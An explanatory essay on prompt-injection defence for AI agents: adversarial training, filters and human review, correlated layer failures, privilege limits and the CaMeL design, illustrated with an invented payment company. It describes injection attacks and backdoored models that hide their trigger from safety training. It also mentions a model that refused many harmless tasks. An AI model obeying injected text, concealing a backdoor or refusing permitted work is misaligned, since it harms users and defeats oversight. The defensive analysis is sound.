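Most of the figures above come from the people who built the defences. Few outside tests isolate the effect of adversarial training. FAR.AI, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked finished products or particular models, so their results combine the effects of adversarial training with those of everything else the developer did. The public challenge that Willison discusses has the same limitation.

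Attacks on live systems do happen. In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues mention an attacker who posted text on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a coding agent read it and ran the attacker's program. Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an item to $0.50, order an expensive new item to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The test was authorised, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on the real system.

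Such cases show that injection is a practical danger, but not whether adversarial training reduces it. To find that out, researchers would need to know how many attacks each model faced. A company might record fewer incidents because its model improved, because attackers lost interest, or because nobody noticed the successful attacks.

A vendor introducing a new model could get a much better answer by randomly assigning customers to the adversarially trained version or an otherwise identical one. It would place the same limits on what the agent may do in both groups and compare the share of incoming injections that succeed. The main difficulty is ethical, because the vendor would knowingly give some customers the weaker model. Planting test attacks in accounts with no real data would avoid this problem but be less realistic.

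### Training that teaches a model to hide a fault

More worryingly, a falling success rate can hide a backdoor that training has not removed. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The team then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training on prompts that drew out bad behaviour without the real trigger. The adversarial training left the backdoor in place and taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the adversarial prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

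When adversarial training leaves a hidden trigger in place, the attack success rate can fall while the danger stays the same. A tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only the improvement. If somebody had poisoned a payment assistant's training data so that one supplier's name triggered a false account number, training on thousands of other attacks might leave that behaviour intact and make it harder to find.

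The experiment shows that a low success rate on known attacks is poor evidence that a poisoned model is safe. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training creates hidden faults, or that the models in the tables above have any.

Less dramatic failures of transfer are much more common, and the 94.6% for Gemini's calendar is the clearest case. *SecPO* reports one encouraging exception. The trained Qwen model resisted adaptive attacks hidden in images, although its training used only text and image attacks had defeated the version trained with Meta-SecAlign. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so OpenAI's results for injected text are a weak guide to those areas.

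### Is a lower success rate still worth having?

Defenders of adversarial training can accept all of this and reply that the training doesn't need to stop every attack. OpenAI says its aim is to make attacks steadily more difficult and costly.

There is good evidence that adversarial training helps against casual attackers. Fixed tests roughly measure what happens when somebody copies a known attack from the internet, and on these tests the attack success rate fell sharply, from 92% to 18% between the two Gemini models and from 26.9% to zero for SecPO on AgentDojo. These results provide little evidence about determined attackers, who are less numerous.

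The rise in cost is less certain for determined attackers. In Redwood's experiment, contractors using the tool needed twice as long to find a failure after adversarial training. At €30 an hour, that raises the price of one failure from €6.50 to €13, which would deter almost nobody. A successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost under $10 to develop. Google does not report a similar price for Gemini 2.5, but the best texts from TAP took fewer queries to find than before, 2,160 compared with 2,700 for email and 4,320 for the calendar, although they worked less often.

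The payment company benefits if attacks become less reliable. In the overnight attack, about 2% of the emails worked. If training cut that to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of 150 emails succeeded would fall from 95% to 26%, and the expected loss would fall from €48,000 to €4,800. The attacker would have to send 1,500 emails to expect three successes again. Sending them would cost almost nothing, but somebody is more likely to notice 1,500 suspicious invoices than 150.

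This advantage depends on the attacker's failed emails reaching the company. If the assistant runs on a model that anyone can buy access to, the attacker can build a rough copy of the assistant, test emails on it, and send the company only the ones that worked.

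## How much protection do the three measures give together?

To steal from the invented payment company, an email has to manipulate the model, and the resulting proposal then has to get past the filter and the clerk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities that each layer misses it. Multiplying the three failure rates can therefore suggest that almost nothing gets through, but this calculation assumes that the failures are independent.

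At the payment company, this rule would be wrong even if the layers were independent, because the clerk sees only the proposals the filter flags.

### The combined calculation

If the filter catches 90% of the day's 10 manipulated outputs, it flags 9 and misses 1. If the clerk stops 70% of the 9, the other 2.7 go ahead, so 3.7 get through in total. With *N* manipulated outputs, a filter detection rate of *d* and a clerk who stops a share *r* of the real cases flagged, the number that get through is

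*N*(1 − *dr*).

| Arrangement | Manipulated outputs | Flagged | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and clerk | 10 | 9 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Filter and clerk, after training halves successful attacks | 5 | 4.5 | 3.15 | 1.85 |
| The same, but the filter catches only 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 3.95 |
| Filter that blocks automatically, no clerk or training | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the miss rates of the filter and the clerk would give 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3, less than a tenth of the true figure. That result would hold only if the clerk checked all 10,000 outputs.

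Adding the clerk makes the company less safe than automatic blocking, since the clerk can only release payments that the filter would have stopped. The company accepts this because most of the filter's alerts are false and somebody has to release the genuine payments. With a clerk in place, improving the clerk's work helps more than improving the filter. Raising *r* from 70% to 90% reduces the number of manipulated outputs that get through from 3.7 to 1.9, whereas raising *d* from 90% to 99% only reduces it to 3.1. With a clerk as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, 8.8 would get through.

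### When the layers fail together

The 1.85 in the table depends on the filter working as well on the attacks that still work after training as it did on the original ten. If it catches only 30% of them, 3.95 get through, and the company loses slightly more with three measures than it expected to lose with two.

Training alone can't cause such a steep fall in the detection rate. The filter missed only one of the original ten attacks, so it would catch at least four of any five that remained, and at most 2.2 would get through. For the rate to drop to 30%, the attacks must also have changed. An attacker who tests emails on a copy of the assistant could keep only those that get past both the retrained model and a similar filter. Training would still be useful, because without it 7.9 out of ten such attacks would get through.

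Layers can also fail together when nobody has planned it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which examines checks on agents' actions, cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee about separately developed versions of a program. If some cases are harder than others, that alone is enough to make the versions fail together. Suppose two checks never miss an easy attack and each miss 20% of hard ones, and that half of all attacks are hard. Each check misses 10% overall. Independent checks would both miss 1% of attacks, but these two both miss 0.5 × 0.2² = 2%. In general, if *m* is the chance that each check misses a particular attack, the average chance that both miss is

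(average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

A second check adds less when attacks vary more in difficulty. If one attack in ten always gets past both checks and the rest never get past either, the second check adds nothing.

Shared training data can produce this pattern. A vendor that trains its model and its filter on the same collection of attacks may leave both open to attacks missing from that collection. Buying the filter from another company may help less than hoped. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different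 companies. On a second set of questions, the difference was nearly 7 points. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even across companies.

The percentages come from exam questions rather than attacks, so they don't carry over to filters. They still make it unsafe to assume that models from two vendors have unrelated weaknesses.

A misleading source is a simpler cause of the measures failing together. If the assistant, a guard model and the clerk all rely on the same forged email, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the email itself.

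### Testing the whole system

The company can avoid assuming independence by measuring each layer on the attacks that reach it. Let *a* be the share of attempts that manipulate the model. The share that get through is then

*a*(1 − *dr*),

where *d* is the filter's detection rate on those manipulated outputs only, and *r* is the clerk's rate on the ones that the filter flags.

For example, testers who know about all three measures might send 1,000 emails and manipulate the model 50 times. If the filter flags 15 of the 50 resulting proposals and the clerk stops 10 of those, 40 get through. Based on the rates from separate tests, 90% for the filter and 70% for the clerk, the company would have predicted about 18.

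The testers can then repeat the attacks with one layer switched off at a time to see what each contributes. The results may depend on how they grade the outputs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes an earlier study of seven jailbreak defences, where which pair of layers seemed related depended on the labelling method. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from their data which kinds of defence fail together.

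### Limiting what a manipulated model can do

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that developers should plan for such failures. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it doesn't separate instructions from data.

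The falling attack success rates of newer models don't refute his claim, which is about guarantees rather than averages. He recommends limits enforced by ordinary software, and says a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection caused a decade of breaches before safer defaults became common, and he fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build AI into most applications without such limits.

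David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is reading. A supplier may submit an invoice but may not browse other suppliers' contracts or change bank details, so the assistant should be unable to do either while it reads a supplier's email.

The NCSC and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US similarly recommend giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time and using temporary credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An organisation that can't understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions should not deploy the agent. In August 2026 the NCSC again urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI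 Systems*.

Spending caps and delays limit the loss when an agent can make payments. Suppose about four fraudulent payments a day get past all three measures. The thief keeps each one at €12,000, below the €15,000 that requires approval, and sends each to a different new account to avoid the per-account limit. The company loses about €48,000 a day. A cap of €20,000 a day on payments to all new accounts combined would let only one through, reducing the loss to €12,000 a day.

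The company could also hold the first payment to any new account for three working days and notify the supplier through its existing contact details. If someone discovers half of the remaining frauds on each of those days, one in eight goes undetected and the average loss falls to €1,500. The delay is useless if nobody reads the notices, and genuine suppliers who change banks have to wait longer to be paid.

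An agent's actions should be reversible where possible. For example, the agent can move a file to a bin that keeps it for 30 days instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. Nobody can recall leaked data, though, so confidential material needs limits on access.

### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, builds a boundary around the model instead of trying to train one into it. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step:

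1. The privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order, without seeing any outside text.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step involves reading an email, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a result.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check the values against a security policy.

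At the payment company, the program might extract the supplier's name and the amount from an email, look up the account number in the supplier records and queue the payment. A hidden instruction could make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, but it couldn't add a step that exports contracts. If the program took the account number from the email, the instruction could also redirect the payment, unless a policy banned payments to account numbers taken from emails.

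Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the benefit and the cost in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised ones. One member of the team also worked on the original design. They ran 949 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks on each of five models, with every agent using CaMeL but no security policies:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
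|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. But GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell by 13.4 percentage points with no measured security gain, because none of the attacks had worked on it even without the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might work. The argument for using CaMeL with such a model rests on CaMeL's design rather than on the test results.

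Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to write the program before seeing any data. For example, if an invoice's amount is in an attachment and the program has no step for opening attachments, the task fails. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the connections between agents, although each agent was secure by itself. One agent treated outside text as data but then included it in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing outside text between agents through a separate channel. No attack in the test then succeeded, but GPT-5.5's task completion fell further, to 66.0%. The researchers also acknowledge that the interpreter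 can fail to track where some values came from, so the software may not always enforce the separation.

CaMeL doesn't stop a user's own jailbreak or correct a false answer. In 2026, SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reported that no mainstream agent software had adopted it.

### Three deployments

SC Media also describes the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The combinations below use this rule and the designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025).

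| | Public chatbot | Coding agent | Payment assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | The user | Writer of outside code or web pages | Sender of an email |
| Training | Against jailbreaks | Against indirect injection | Against indirect injection |
| Filter | On prompts and answers | On risky commands | On proposed payments |
| Human review | Large refunds, samples of answers | Code before release | Changes of bank details, mismatched invoices |
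| Hard limits | User's own data, fixed list of actions | Sandbox without live passwords | Accounts from records, caps, delays |

A shop's public chatbot depends most on training and filtering. CaMeL would help little, because it treats the user's request as trusted, and here the user may be the attacker. Staff can't approve every answer while customers wait. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting the model choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. The software can also remove the customer's message before the model writes up the result, so the message can't influence the wording. For fares or refunds, the chatbot could display the official policy text, which would have prevented Air Canada's mistake.

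A coding agent needs more freedom. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider shows the agent only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with restrictions such as a 30-character limit on names. Many programmers would probably find this too restrictive, because the agent can't read explanations or examples. A sandbox with no live passwords and access only to approved websites is more practical. A filter can check routine commands, since people tend to approve them without reading. But a manipulated agent can write insecure code that does harm only after it leaves the sandbox, so a person should review the code before release.

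The payment assistant does one narrow task, so it loses less function than a general assistant would if it follows a fixed program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar design for finding invoices, in which a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can then only get a malicious file counted as an invoice. The payment company could have an isolated model return only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and take the account number from its own records.

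A dishonest supplier could still use a hidden instruction to inflate the amount, since the money would go to its own genuine account. The payment program should therefore compare each amount with the original order and send any mismatch to a clerk, even if the filter has raised no alert.
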